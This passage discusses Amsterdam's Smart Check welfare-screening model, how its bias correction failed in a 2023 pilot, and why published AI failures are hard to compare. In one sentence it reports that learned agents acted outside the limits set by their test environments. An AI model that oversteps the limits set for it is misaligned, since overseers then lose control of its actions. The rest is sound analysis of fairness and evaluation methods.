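Amsterdam later tried to do better with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that needed investigation. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), after the city gave journalists access to the model and its results. The rules again left the decision to people, and a flag only led a caseworker to look more closely. The model was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind that did well in the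 heart study. It used 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefits and assets, and left out gender, nationality and age.

Developers trained the model on past investigations, and it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. Leaving out nationality was not enough to prevent this, because other characteristics can carry much the same information. The developers then reweighted the past cases in training, which reduced the difference on their test data.

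In 2023, the city ran a pilot on real applications and compared the model with its caseworkers' usual selection. The bias reappeared in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

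The fault probably lay in the data. Records of past investigations reflect whom caseworkers chose to investigate and what they counted as a problem, and the people who applied during the pilot may have differed from those in the records. The city could read the model but could not tell from it in advance how the correction would work on new applicants. It found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model.

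Amsterdam avoided a scandal mainly because it tested the model before relying on it and was willing to stop. Transparency made it easier for outsiders to examine the attempt. The two Dutch cases suggest that the claims office should check how harshly its rules treat a person whose letter the classifier gets wrong before deciding how readable the classifier has to be.

### Why published cases are hard to compare

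Investigators can trace how a failure passed from one part of a system to the next, which an average score cannot show. Few people would have guessed from the accuracy of Uber's perception software that changing an object's label would erase its history. But the public hears about only some failures. A death leads to an official investigation and a scandal to a parliamentary inquiry, while an appeal sent to the wrong queue may never be noticed. Companies also have some control over which incidents outsiders learn about. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that learned agents had acted outside the limits set by their test environments.

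The number of reported failures is poor evidence of whether opaque components are more dangerous than transparent ones. Suppose 900 organisations use opaque models, 100 use transparent ones, and 2% of each group have a serious failure. The press would report 18 failures of opaque models and two of transparent ones, even though the risk was the same. Reported successes are also a biased sample, because suppliers have little reason to publicise trials that went badly.

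Only the Stockfish developers had a good readable component and an opaque one doing the same job under the same conditions. The two Epic models differed in too many ways at once, and the other cases include no such comparison. Hospitals used one method that other organisations could copy. After they switched to Epic's second model, the software kept calculating the first model's scores in the background without showing them to staff, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two models on the same patients. The claims office could likewise run a readable classifier in the background alongside its opaque one. Clerks could then read a random sample of all the letters, and a larger sample of those the two classified differently, to find out how many appeals each would have lost.
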